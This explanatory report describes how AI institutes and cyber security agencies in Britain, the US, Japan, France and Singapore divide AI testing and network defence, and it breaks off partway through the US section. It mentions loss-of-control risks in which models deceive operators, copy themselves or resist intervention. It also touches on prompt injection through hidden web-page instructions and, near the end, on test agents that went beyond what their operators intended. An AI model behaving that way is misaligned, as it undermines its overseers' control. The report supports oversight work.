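# How AI Institutes and National Cyber Security Agencies Work Together

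## What AI institutes and cyber security agencies each do

Since late 2023, several governments have set up AI institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Most of those governments already had a cyber security agency, which protects public networks, advises everyone else on protecting theirs, and helps when someone breaks in. The two kinds of body began working together because AI models became able to find and exploit software flaws, which the agencies deal with daily, and because the models are themselves software running on computers that people attack. Britain, the United States, Japan and France now each have both. Roughly speaking, the institutes have expertise in AI models and the agencies in networks, and neither has much power to compel private companies to act.

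### AI institutes

Britain founded the first institute in November 2023. Its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed four things to test for. The first was misuse, or how much a model would help someone commit cyber crime, acquire a weapon or spread disinformation. The others were harm to society, such as manipulation or biased answers; the strength of developers' safeguards; and loss of control, in which a model deceives its operators, copies itself or resists intervention.

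Safeguards are the measures a developer takes to prevent misuse of a model. The developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, add filters that block dangerous questions or answers, and watch accounts for suspicious use. Institute staff try to get round all of these, as a determined attacker would. Concerns about loss of control are mostly about AI agents, which are models connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that they can carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision.

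To test the most capable models (frontier models), the institute usually has to ask the developer for access before release, while there is still time to make changes. The British institute has a fair amount to offer in return, with more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. It can also draw on secret knowledge. The founding paper argued that only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because such tests need very sensitive information. A company that wants to know whether its model would help a hostile state has few other ways to find out.

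That gives developers a reason to cooperate but no obligation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. A day later, the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached the same view in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which says that under a voluntary system the government can't be sure that companies will let it see new models early, tell it about incidents, or act when it judges a model differently from them.

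The last of these would remain a problem even if every developer shared every model. The British institute is not a regulator. Its founders gave it no responsibility for release decisions and said that it would not designate any system as "safe". The reasons for this limited role are technical as well as political. Testers can show that a model is able to break into a network by watching it do so, but they can't show that it is unable to, because a failed attempt shows only that the model failed that time, with those tools and instructions.

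The American institute works in much the same way. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, mainly in cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In May 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the limits of the role, saying of AI models that "we're not going to regulate it," according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

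Open-weight models are the one large exception to institutes' dependence on developers. Their developers publish the trained models for anyone to download, so an institute can test them without permission. The American center has assessed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro this way. But such testing can start only after release, when nobody can recall the model and anyone with the skill can remove its safeguards.

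Japan's institute, J-AISI, puts more of its effort into methods and guides. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) describes its role as supporting public and private efforts to use AI safely. It examines ways of evaluating models, drafts standards, and publishes handbooks on topics such as red teaming (staging attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) and responding to AI incidents. It belongs to a network of ten members that Britain currently coordinates. Another member, the European Union, is the clearest exception to the rule that institutes lack regulatory power, because its AI Office can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them.

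### Cyber security agencies

Much of a cyber security agency's work concerns vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its setup that let an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. The software's maker normally writes the patch, and whoever runs the software is responsible for installing it. There can be thousands of organisations running the software, some of which do not know they have it.

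The agencies rarely do either job for anyone else. What they do falls under four headings.

- **Threat assessment.** Analysts combine secret intelligence with reports of past attacks to judge who is attacking, by what means, and what is likely to change. An early judgment on AI came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*, recall its warning that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the following two years. In British intelligence usage those words stand for a probability of about 95% or more.
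- **Advice.** The agencies publish guidance on building and running systems securely, and alerts when a particular danger is urgent. Most private readers are free to ignore both.
- **Handling vulnerabilities.** Someone who finds a flaw reports it in private to the maker, often through an agency when the maker is hard to reach or many products share the flaw. The maker prepares a patch, and only then do the parties publish. Timing matters because attackers can study a new patch to work out what it repairs. From that day, anyone who has not installed it is in more danger than before.
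- **Incident response.** After a break-in, specialists work out how the intruder got in, help the victim to shut the intruder out and restore its systems, and warn others who may be next.

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) is GCHQ's American counterpart. GCHQ and the NSA break into foreign systems as well as defending their own, so an unpatched flaw can be useful to them. Britain and the US each have a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret, with disclosure as the usual default.

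### Names, parents and powers

The agencies are mostly older than the institutes, and some have binding powers. These reach mainly into government networks.

| Body | Parent | Founded | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (AISI), UK | Cabinet Office, since the July 2026 reorganisation | November 2023 | None to compel access or stop a release |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), UK | GCHQ | October 2016 | Advises and assists; not a regulator |
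| CAISSI, US | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Announced November 2023 | None over developers; voluntary agreements |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), US | Department of Homeland Security | November 2018 | Can give binding orders to federal civilian agencies; mostly advises companies |
| National Security Agency (NSA), US | Department of Defense | November 1952 | Oversees security of classified and military systems; advises others |
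| J-AISI, Japan | Secretariat inside IPA, under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency | February 2024 | None over developers; issues guides |
| IPA, Japan | Economy ministry | January 2004, in its present form | Monitors and audits public bodies for the government |
| National Cybersecurity Office, Japan | Cabinet Secretariat | July 2025 | Coordinates cyber security across ministries |

Several of these names are recent. The British institute began as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, keeping its initials. On 21 July 2026, ministers announced the abolition of its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports that AI policy and "engagement with" the institute are moving to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.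 The British Society for Immunology told its members that the institute itself is moving there. Cyber security policy went to a different department, and Grace Carter of the software company Elastic, quoted in SC Media UK, asks whether the two policies can stay coordinated.

The American institute started as the US AI Safety Institute. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), a post from the advocacy group ARI, says Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both countries removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other.

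CAISSI gained the second S in its acronym in autumn 2026. NIST's page gives the full name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The page does not date the change, but the cause was probably an executive order of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". NIST had a general AI page headed "Super intelligence" by 30 September. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page updated in November 2026, cites the order as the reason NASA changed its own vocabulary.

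NIST does not use the new word to mean a machine far beyond human ability, though the word suggests one. In its June 2025 announcements, NIST made CAISI industry's main contact in government for testing and research on "commercial AI systems". CAISSI has the same task in nearly the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI". Readers can therefore infer little from the new name about any change in the center's work.

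Japan's AI institute has kept its name, but its host, IPA, changed its English name from Information-technology Promotion Agency to Innovation Platform Agency in mid-2026. IPA's Japanese name did not change. Cyber Policy Portal's *Information-Technology Promotion Agency (IPA), Japan* still uses the old English name. The National Cybersecurity Office replaced NISC, an earlier government cyber security center, in July 2025.

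### Three questions they share

People use "AI and cyber security" to refer to at least three different subjects, and much of the confusion about who should do what comes from treating them as one.

**How can people secure AI systems?** AI systems can themselves be attacked. A thief may copy a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, and then run the model with enough computing power. An attacker may also hide instructions in a web page so that an AI agent reading the page obeys them. Protecting weights involves ordinary network defence, which the agencies have taught for years. Hidden instructions are a less familiar problem because they exploit how the model treats text, which no conventional patch can fix. Guidance on securing AI systems therefore needs both the agencies' expertise in network defence and the institutes' expertise in how models behave.

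**How well can models hack?** The institutes lead on testing models as attackers or attackers' assistants, since they have the access and the testing staff. The results matter to the agencies mainly as a forecast of what attackers will be able to do. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap was six to ten months. Safeguards on closed models therefore delay attackers' access to similar capabilities, but the delay seems to be shrinking.

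AI models that can find flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders. British officials have tried this in two pilots on government systems, which helped to identify and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Cyber security agencies and the people who run the networks have to lead this work because AI institutes don't run the systems that need repair, such as those for hospitals or taxes.

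Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A model can be very good at hacking and still be easy to hijack, and a weak model that schedules appointments can be badly insecure without being able to attack anybody. Hacking ability and defence are more closely linked, since both depend on finding flaws, but a high score in a hacking test does not show whether the defender can install a patch in time.

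### An invented case: a flaw in hospital software

Suppose a developer gives AISI a new model three weeks before release. The testers run it as an agent and let it examine widely used software, including a program that sends laboratory results to hospital wards. After a few hours, the agent finds a flaw in it that lets anyone on a hospital's network alter those results without a password.

The testers now know that the flaw exists, how much work the model needed to find it, and whether last year's models miss it. Nobody in the health service knows any of this. With a little more work, the testers can say whether the developer's safeguards would stop an ordinary customer from repeating the search. They can take these findings to the developer and press for stronger safeguards or a later release, but they cannot insist on either. They also don't know how many hospitals run the program or whether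 criminals are already using the flaw.

The NCSC is better placed on both counts. Its staff can look for signs of the flaw in past incidents and ask their intelligence colleagues whether anyone has shown an interest in the product. They can contact the software's maker in confidence, agree on a date for the patch, warn the hospitals, and help any that have already been broken into. But they need the institute's technical details to show the maker what to repair, and its assessment of the model to judge how urgent the repair is. The maker may have months if only an unreleased model can find the flaw, but if a freely available model can find it, someone else may already have done so. The four-to-seven-month lag of open-weight models gives a rough idea of the longest safe delay, though it is an average over many tasks and could be quite wrong for a particular flaw.

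The institute needs the NCSC to tell its testers whether the flaw was new and whether it mattered in practice. Without that feedback, the testers cannot distinguish a dangerous discovery from one with little practical importance, and they cannot use the result to improve the next test.

However well AISI and the NCSC cooperate, most of the work falls to others. The maker has to write the patch. Each hospital has to find out whether it runs the program, check that the new version does not break anything, and choose a time when the wards can do without laboratory results. The parliamentary committee made the general point that AI discovery of vulnerabilities protects key services only when someone can identify the affected systems and deploy the fixes. Neither AISI nor the NCSC can order a hospital to take these steps.

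Agencies in other countries would have different powers to deal with the same flaw. In the United States, CISA could order federal civilian agencies to install the patch, including at the government's hospitals for military veterans. It could not order private hospitals to do so, but would send them an alert urging them to install it. In Japan, the report would go to IPA, which takes reports of software flaws from the public and houses the secretariat of J-AISI.

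## How the two are tied together in Britain, Japan and France

A government that sets up an AI institute has to decide how closely to tie it to the cyber security agency. In Britain the two are separate bodies that work as partners. Japan placed its institute's staff inside IPA, an older technology agency with a large security arm, although IPA is not the national authority for cyber security. France made its cyber security agency a member of the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with bodies like Britain's AISI and note that Britain often helped to set them up. So the arrangements probably differ more because of which public bodies each country already had than because of different ideas about testing AI.

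One practical way to compare them is to ask who could settle a disagreement by instructing both sides.

| Country | AI institute | Cyber security agency | Lowest office with a hold over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AISI, in the Cabinet Office | NCSC, in GCHQ, which answers to the foreign secretary | The prime minister |
| Japan | J-AISI, with its secretariat in IPA | National Cybersecurity Office, in the Cabinet Secretariat | The prime minister, though IPA's head is in charge of IPA's own security staff |
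| France | INESIA, a joint undertaking of four public bodies | ANSSI, in the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security | The General Secretariat, which helps to steer INESIA |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University | Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | The digital ministry, which manages the agency and whose media and technology regulator helps to fund the centre |

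Most joint work doesn't need an order from a higher authority. It depends more on whether the AI institute and the cyber security agency each have something the other wants, and in Britain they do.

### Britain: two partners

Government responsibility for AI safety testing in Britain "largely sits with" AISI, according to the NCSC's technical director for AI security research, who gives only her first name, Kate. The NCSC joins in where that testing overlaps with its own job as the national technical authority on cyber security, particularly on models that are good at hacking and on the strength of safeguards. Kate described this division of work in a 2026 interview with Grant Powell for BCS, the professional body for computing.

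The two bodies' expertise overlaps. The NCSC has its own AI researchers, including Kate, and it published principles for securing machine learning before AISI existed. Kate also doubts how much testing can settle. She told Powell that test environments differ from real ones, and that nobody can test every capability of an AI model as they might with ordinary software. She recommends designing systems so that a failure does limited damage. For the NCSC, then, AISI's results are useful evidence about a danger, but an organisation should be able to withstand a model that the testers misjudged.

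According to the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, AISI staff begin their work on hacking by working with the NCSC and other security specialists to identify ways attackers could use AI to do serious harm. For each one, AISI defines what a model would have to be able to do and tries to understand how much expertise a person would need to get the model to do it. Its staff then build tests for those abilities. For an attack on a water company, for example, one test might be whether a model can find a route from the office computers to the pump controls. The NCSC's knowledge counts most at the start, because AISI could measure any number of hacking skills and the NCSC has a better idea of which ones real attackers lack.

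The roles are reversed for guidance, which the NCSC writes with AISI's help. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament as AI minister, Narayan (2026) named three documents in which protections against autonomous AI systems might need strengthening. They are a forthcoming statutory code of practice, the NCSC's technical guidance and the Cyber Assessment Framework, the NCSC's method for checking the defences of organisations that run essential services. AISI's task is to provide evidence and technical expertise for this work.

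#### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

AISI and the NCSC also both take part in a third body, the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR). Pat McFadden, then the senior Cabinet Office minister, announced it at a NATO cyber conference in London in November 2024. The government provided £8.22 million to start it and invited companies to add funding. LASR's researchers study how AI affects national security, including how attackers may use it and how to protect AI systems.

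Its government partners include GCHQ, the NCSC, AISI and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (the defence ministry's research arm). Its other partners include the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast, the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) and Plexal, a London company that runs programmes for start-ups.

LASR is small; its initial funding is about an eighth of AISI's annual funding. Its main advantage is that academics and start-ups can work on problems that matter to GCHQ without joining GCHQ. LASR also gives AISI another source of advice on which attacks are worth worrying about, and AISI names both LASR and the NCSC as partners in choosing its cyber scenarios.

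#### What the new name changed

When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed AISI in February 2025, he said its work would not change. He also said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Under the plans announced then, AISI would work more closely with LASR and the national security community, drawing on the NCSC's expertise, and would run a new team on criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office.

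The practical change for the NCSC was modest. Cyber misuse had been on AISI's agenda since its founding paper of 2023, and the director of GCHQ had sat on the advisory board of the government taskforce from which AISI grew. AISI also did not become purely a security body, and the research agenda it published as the AI Security Institute still covers persuasion and manipulation by AI, and the effects of widespread AI use on the economy and society. The renaming seems mostly to have shown outsiders, including a new American administration that disliked the word "safety", which parts of the work ministers cared about most.

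#### Different ministers

The reorganisation of July 2026 probably matters more to the partnership. Until then, one department was responsible for both AISI and cyber security policy. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reports that cyber security policy has moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, while the business department has AI investment and infrastructure. Nearly two months after the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced the changes, ministers admitted that a few policy areas had still not been assigned to a department and that some staff did not know where they would work.

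The NCSC did not move, so the technical staff on each side still have the same colleagues to call. Anything that needs a minister's decision has become harder. A proposal to put AISI's findings into rules for hospitals or power companies now involves the ministers for cyber security and for security, as well as the AI minister, who has posts in both the prime minister's office and the business department. Departments have managed to work together at least once, when the Cabinet Office published its October 2026 package of AI defences jointly with AISI, the NCSC and the culture department.

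In return, AISI has gained unusually direct access to the prime minister for a body with a hundred or so technical staff. Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026. She then became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The taskforce sits at the centre of government and sets overall AI strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

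### Should AISI have legal powers?

AISI exists at ministers' discretion. No act of Parliament sets out its duties, and ministers could rename or move it without passing a law, as they have done. The debate over whether to change this matters to the NCSC, because AISI would learn different things from the companies as a regulator than as a voluntary testing partner.

Before the 2024 general election, the Commons science committee raised concerns about Politico reports that AISI could not get some developers' models for testing before release, according to Computer Weekly. The developers had agreed to such testing at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. In its reply to the committee, the next government accepted the need for a law on AI. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, it promised to consult on binding rules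 for the companies with the most powerful models, and to put AISI on a statutory footing.

Those two promises are different, though people often confuse them. A statutory footing would write AISI into law, which would make it harder to abolish and could protect its independence, but would not by itself let it demand anything from a company. SCL describes the aim as strengthening AISI's *voluntary* collaboration with developers. The campaign group ControlAI cites the government's promise in support of an independent regulator with authority to enforce safety standards on frontier models. By November 2026 Britain had neither. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the country still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

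#### Seventeen days without new models

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until American agencies had reviewed them. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the models went to partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

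The White House soon relented, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interprets this as a softening of the US position on international safety work. On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government.

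The interruption lasted 17 days by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. Open-weight developers take months to catch up, so the NCSC may have lost little, but a longer interruption would have deprived it of early warning. The American reasoning is also awkward for Britain because it is sensible from a defender's point of view. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, whoever sees it first can start repairs first, and the White House wanted Americans to be first.

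#### The case for powers, and the replies

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report five weeks after access resumed. It lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no statutory powers to get access to models, no duty to report incidents, and no power to restrict or halt a release. The committee believes the government, which is answerable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts.

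The committee itself gives one of several replies, which is that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. If AISI had held a legal right to see new models in September, OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced a British demand to share them and an American request to withhold them. It is hard to believe that they would have chosen Britain. Still, the European Union's AI Office has powers over American developers because they want to sell in the EU, and Britain could use its own, smaller market in the same way. But a threat to restrict sales works better on products already on the market than on a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

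Another reply is that companies tell a partner more than they tell a regulator. The NCSC's practice lends this some support. It wants victims of cyber attacks to call for help early, and in 2023 it agreed with the Information Commissioner's Office, which can fine companies over data breaches, that it would not pass on information from a victim without the victim's consent. A developer that feared a ban might likewise show AISI only what the law required. But companies that share information out of goodwill can stop without notice, as nearly happened in September.

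British cyber security offers a way round part of this problem. The NCSC writes the Cyber Assessment Framework, but enforcement is left to the regulators for energy, transport and other sectors, which use the framework to judge the companies they oversee. Parliament could treat AI the same way, giving another body the right to demand a model and leaving AISI to test it. Most of the committee's ten gaps in the country's arrangements could be closed without making AISI the enforcer. Companies would still have less reason to be frank, because a bad result could lead to an order, though perhaps the effect would be smaller than if AISI issued the orders itself.

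Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make AISI less dependent on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of AI testing firms. AISI would help set the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation body would certify firms that met them. They also propose that AISI research ways to check developers' claims and trace what AI agents do. They concede that the first of these would need a political decision to widen AISI's remit, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. The plan would give AISI plenty of work it could continue during the next dispute with Washington. But the NCSC would still want to know what an unreleased model can do, and a British testing firm would have no more right to see the model than AISI has.

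Ministers have not ruled out legislation. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He also argued that the state needs expertise as well as laws, citing Britain's first factory inspectors, whom Parliament created in 1833 because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. But those inspectors had the right to enter mills without the owner's consent, and AISI's staff have no comparable right.

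On 30 November Burnham went a little further before a committee of MPs. He called for rapid reporting of incidents and for independent experts to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He did not announce a bill, but offered these as principles to start a conversation before Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

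Burnham based his case on evidence from both AISI and the NCSC. The day before, AISI had written to him that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though it called this highly uncertain. The NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the rise in reports could come from victims who have learned to look for AI, but a jump that large is hard to explain by that alone.

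### Japan: a host

Japan's institute is housed within IPA, an economy ministry agency that dates back to 1970. IPA sets national examinations for IT engineers and promotes digital skills and shared technical standards. It also has a large security arm, which takes in reports of software flaws, helps organisations that face targeted attacks, certifies the security of products and trains people who protect factories and power plants. Its partner in handling reported flaws is JPCERT/CC, a non-profit response team that contacts the software's makers and coordinates the repair.

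Japan's national cyber agency is the National Cybersecurity Office, which can direct the ministries. It also coordinates the policy within which IPA does its technical work for the government. For the reasons above, foreign readers often mistake IPA for the national agency, but it answers to one ministry and cannot direct the others.

The National Cybersecurity Office sits on a council one level above the secretariat of the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI). The Cabinet Office leads the council, whose members also include the National Security Secretariat, the police and the defence ministry. In July 2026, J-AISI listed 12 ministries and agencies and five related organisations as participants. The council reviews government policy on AI safety, and J-AISI reports its plans and results to it. A steering committee under J-AISI's executive director oversees individual projects. The council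 has added the health, agriculture and land ministries since J-AISI opened, as more parts of government have taken an interest in AI.

Beneath the council, the secretariat has three teams, for strategy and planning, for evaluation and research, and for security. The security team works inside IPA, which already deals with software flaws and attacks every day. None of the countries here comes closer to putting AI testers and cyber specialists in one building. J-AISI and IPA also share some people, such as Kenji Hiramoto, one of J-AISI's deputy executive directors, who has also headed IPA's center for digital infrastructure.

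The executive director, Akiko Murakami, came from outside government, having built her career at IBM and the insurer Sompo. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) also lists her as the Sompo group's chief data officer. Her industry ties suit an institute that wants companies to use its guides, but they would be more awkward if J-AISI had to judge products that an insurer buys or insures.

So far it has mostly written guides. The best known, first published in September 2024, is the one on red teaming. It takes an organisation through three stages:

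1. Plan the exercise, which includes choosing a team and working out how people will use the system and what could go wrong.
2. Design and carry out the attacks, such as hidden instructions meant to make a chatbot reveal private data.
3. Report the results and plan the repairs.

The guide's March 2025 revision added a worked exercise. The method is similar to testing a company's network for weaknesses, and it reflects IPA's experience. The guide is for businesses that build or offer AI systems, and it mostly covers the security of AI rather than how well models can hack.

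IPA has also contributed work under its own name, including a 2024 survey of Japanese office workers about AI at work. Of those whose organisations used AI or planned to, about six in ten saw a security threat in it, yet fewer than one in five said their organisations had proper rules for using generative AI. The survey showed J-AISI that its guides were most needed by businesses that had started using AI before setting rules for its use, though it couldn't show how many of the workers' worries were justified.

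The arrangement makes it easy for the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) to produce practical guidance, and the institute's work shows the industry ministry's influence. J-AISI runs a working group, with members mainly from private companies, on subjects including healthcare, robotics and data quality, and has published a handbook for chief AI officers. Testing the secret hacking abilities of unreleased models would suit an agency that trains engineers and promotes industry less well. J-AISI has begun to make contacts for such work, and signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025.

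J-AISI also needs more people. It had only a few dozen staff in late 2025, when the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for doubling the number quickly and eventually reaching about 200, in line with Britain. If it grows that large, the government may have to decide whether the secretariat still needs to be inside IPA.

### France: a member

France went furthest in joining the two. In January 2025, shortly before the Paris AI summit, the government announced INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. The name suggests a building with staff, but the announcement created no new legal body. INESIA brings together teams from four existing ones:

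- ANSSI, the national cyber security agency, which dates from 2009;
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science;
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing, which checks everything from medical devices to scales and has tested AI systems for years;
- PEReN, a small group of government data scientists that helps regulators examine online platforms and their algorithms.

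The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which coordinates security policy for the prime minister, steers INESIA for the government along with the Directorate General for Enterprise, the part of the economy ministry responsible for industry. ANSSI, the French cyber agency, does some of INESIA's work, and its parent body, the SGDSN, helps decide what that work will be. In Britain, the NCSC has no comparable say over AISI's programme.

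ANSSI also differs from the NCSC. The French state separates network defence from foreign intelligence, so ANSSI, unlike the NCSC, does not belong to a service that breaks into other countries' systems. ANSSI can impose security rules on operators of vital infrastructure, while the NCSC can only advise them. If INESIA's members found that an AI system was putting a power company at risk, ANSSI would already have some authority over the company, but no member would have authority over the model's developer.

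The skills of INESIA's four members should complement one another. Inria can study how models work, LNE knows how to run a test that others can repeat, PEReN can examine a company's system from outside, and ANSSI knows the attackers. The government gave INESIA the jobs of analysing risks to national security, supporting the enforcement of AI rules, and evaluating models' performance and reliability. This breadth is also a drawback, because each member has other duties and its own superiors, and INESIA, which has no staff of its own, cannot easily assign fifty people to a new model for three weeks.

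INESIA has published much less than AISI. Its clearest technical contribution is to joint tests with other countries. In July 2025 members of the international network of AI institutes, including France, published a joint exercise in testing AI agents in several languages. Singapore led the part on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and Britain led the part on cyber security. The main aim was to learn how to test agents consistently, for example whether small changes in the set-up alter the results. ANSSI is a member of INESIA but still publishes its own advice on securing AI, as it did before INESIA existed. INESIA has therefore not become the body that usually speaks for the French state on AI security.

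### Singapore: a university beside an agency

Singapore's AI institute is the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The government founded the centre in 2022 with S$50 million to study privacy and trustworthy technology, and made it the AI institute in 2024. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published its own guidelines on securing AI systems in October 2024, with a companion guide of practical measures, and later drafted an addition on AI agents. The split suits both, since academics can research testing methods without having to issue official advice, and the agency can write for companies it already deals with. But a university is less suited to handling secret intelligence or unpublished flaws in software that a bank is still using, so that work has to happen elsewhere.

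### Does closeness help?

AISI has tested frontier models more than the institutes in the other three countries, yet its country keeps AI testers and cyber specialists in separate organisations. This proves little against the usual argument that the two groups should work side by side because they need each other's knowledge, since AISI also started first and has far more money. It does suggest that sharing an office matters less than having enough people who can do the tests.

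Staffing may even be a reason to keep an AI institute at some distance from older agencies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government although it pays less than private companies, and the institute says it has hired from leading companies and universities. A separate body can offer such people an unusual mission and early access to new models. A job on an older agency's pay scale, under managers with other priorities, is probably harder to sell. But a country that houses its institute in an existing body, or forms it from several, can start with people it already employs. Japan opened J-AISI about two months after announcing it, and France did not have to recruit anyone before launching INESIA.

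There is little evidence on how quickly the institutes and cyber agencies work together. J-AISI published its red-teaming guide within eight months of opening, which is quick for a government, but one team can write a guide alone, so this is a poor measure of cooperation. A better measure would be the time between an institute finding a dangerous ability or flaw and the cyber agency acting on it, which governments do not routinely publish.

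AISI's own mistake in the summer of 2026 is the best test of whether a good relationship is enough. AISI was one of several organisations whose AI agents went beyond what their operators intended during tests. Narayan told Parliament that existing good practice of the kind the NCSC recommends, together with thorough monitoring, would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. AISI had counted the NCSC among its partners for years, but its own testers had evidently not followed that practice. In AISI's defence, it had deliberately allowed internet access to see what the agents could do, and the NCSC published its specific advice on deploying AI agents only in August. AISI has since drawn on NCSC advice to tighten internet access, monitor its tests as they run and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it tests agents. An agency with a formal role in approving the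 test set-up might have caught the problem sooner, but it might also have made every test slower to arrange.

In principle, the main risk of AISI's closeness to government is a loss of independence. AISI is now in the prime minister's department, and its former technology chief was also his adviser, so staff might hesitate to publish something embarrassing. Two recent events are good signs. According to Narayan, AISI stopped the tests that had gone wrong, investigated them and published the results. In November it also sent the prime minister a warning about loss of control, which he then made public, though the warning suited his aim of putting AI at the top of his G20 agenda. A harder test would be whether AISI published a finding that embarrassed a company whose investment the government wanted.

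Another worry is that the NCSC is part of GCHQ, which has its own interest in unpatched flaws. Researchers and developers who want every flaw fixed may trust AISI less the closer it gets to the NCSC. British officials reply that disclosure is the default, and that only an intelligence agency can tell AISI what hostile states are trying to do. French officials have a simpler answer because ANSSI does no foreign hacking, but ANSSI has to get intelligence about hostile states from other services.

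## Who tests and who defends in the United States

In the United States, the AI institute (CAISI) and the main cyber security agencies (CISA and the NSA) belong to three different departments, so only the president can give orders to all of them. Since 2024 the government has tried three ways of getting them to work together. The first was a task force under the AI institute. In June 2026 an executive order let the NSA's director decide how good at hacking a model must be before it needs special handling. In the autumn, White House officials took over much of the coordination themselves. CISA, which deals most with hospitals, water companies and local governments, had a seat in the first two arrangements but has no visible seat in the third.

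### The TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, launched the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the members would test advanced models together in fields such as nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyber security, critical infrastructure and conventional military power.

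The institute needed the help because its staff know how to question a model but often can't tell whether the answer is dangerous. If a model explains how to make a part for a nuclear weapon, only a weapons specialist can tell whether it would work, and secrecy rules may stop the specialist from telling the institute why. Hacking is easier to judge because testers can watch a model break into a practice network, but they may still not know whether hostile states could already do the same without AI.

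NIST expects each member to lend its expertise, technical infrastructure and other resources, but does not itemise them. The members' ordinary work suggests what each is there for:

- The AI institute chairs the task force, deals with the developers and knows how to test models.
- The Defense Department takes part through the NSA, which knows how states break into networks, and through the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which brings AI into military use.
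- The Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories know about nuclear weapons and have some of the government's most powerful computers.
- The Department of Homeland Security, including CISA, knows which civilian systems the country depends on and how people attack them.
- The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, can judge answers about biology.

By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies. In March, NIST had described the group as consisting only of its founding members, so the additional agencies either joined that spring or have smaller roles.

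### From a company to a classified test

A model reaches the task force through the center's agreements with developers. NIST's 5 May announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and its March presentation to its advisory committee (NIST, 2026) explain most of this process.

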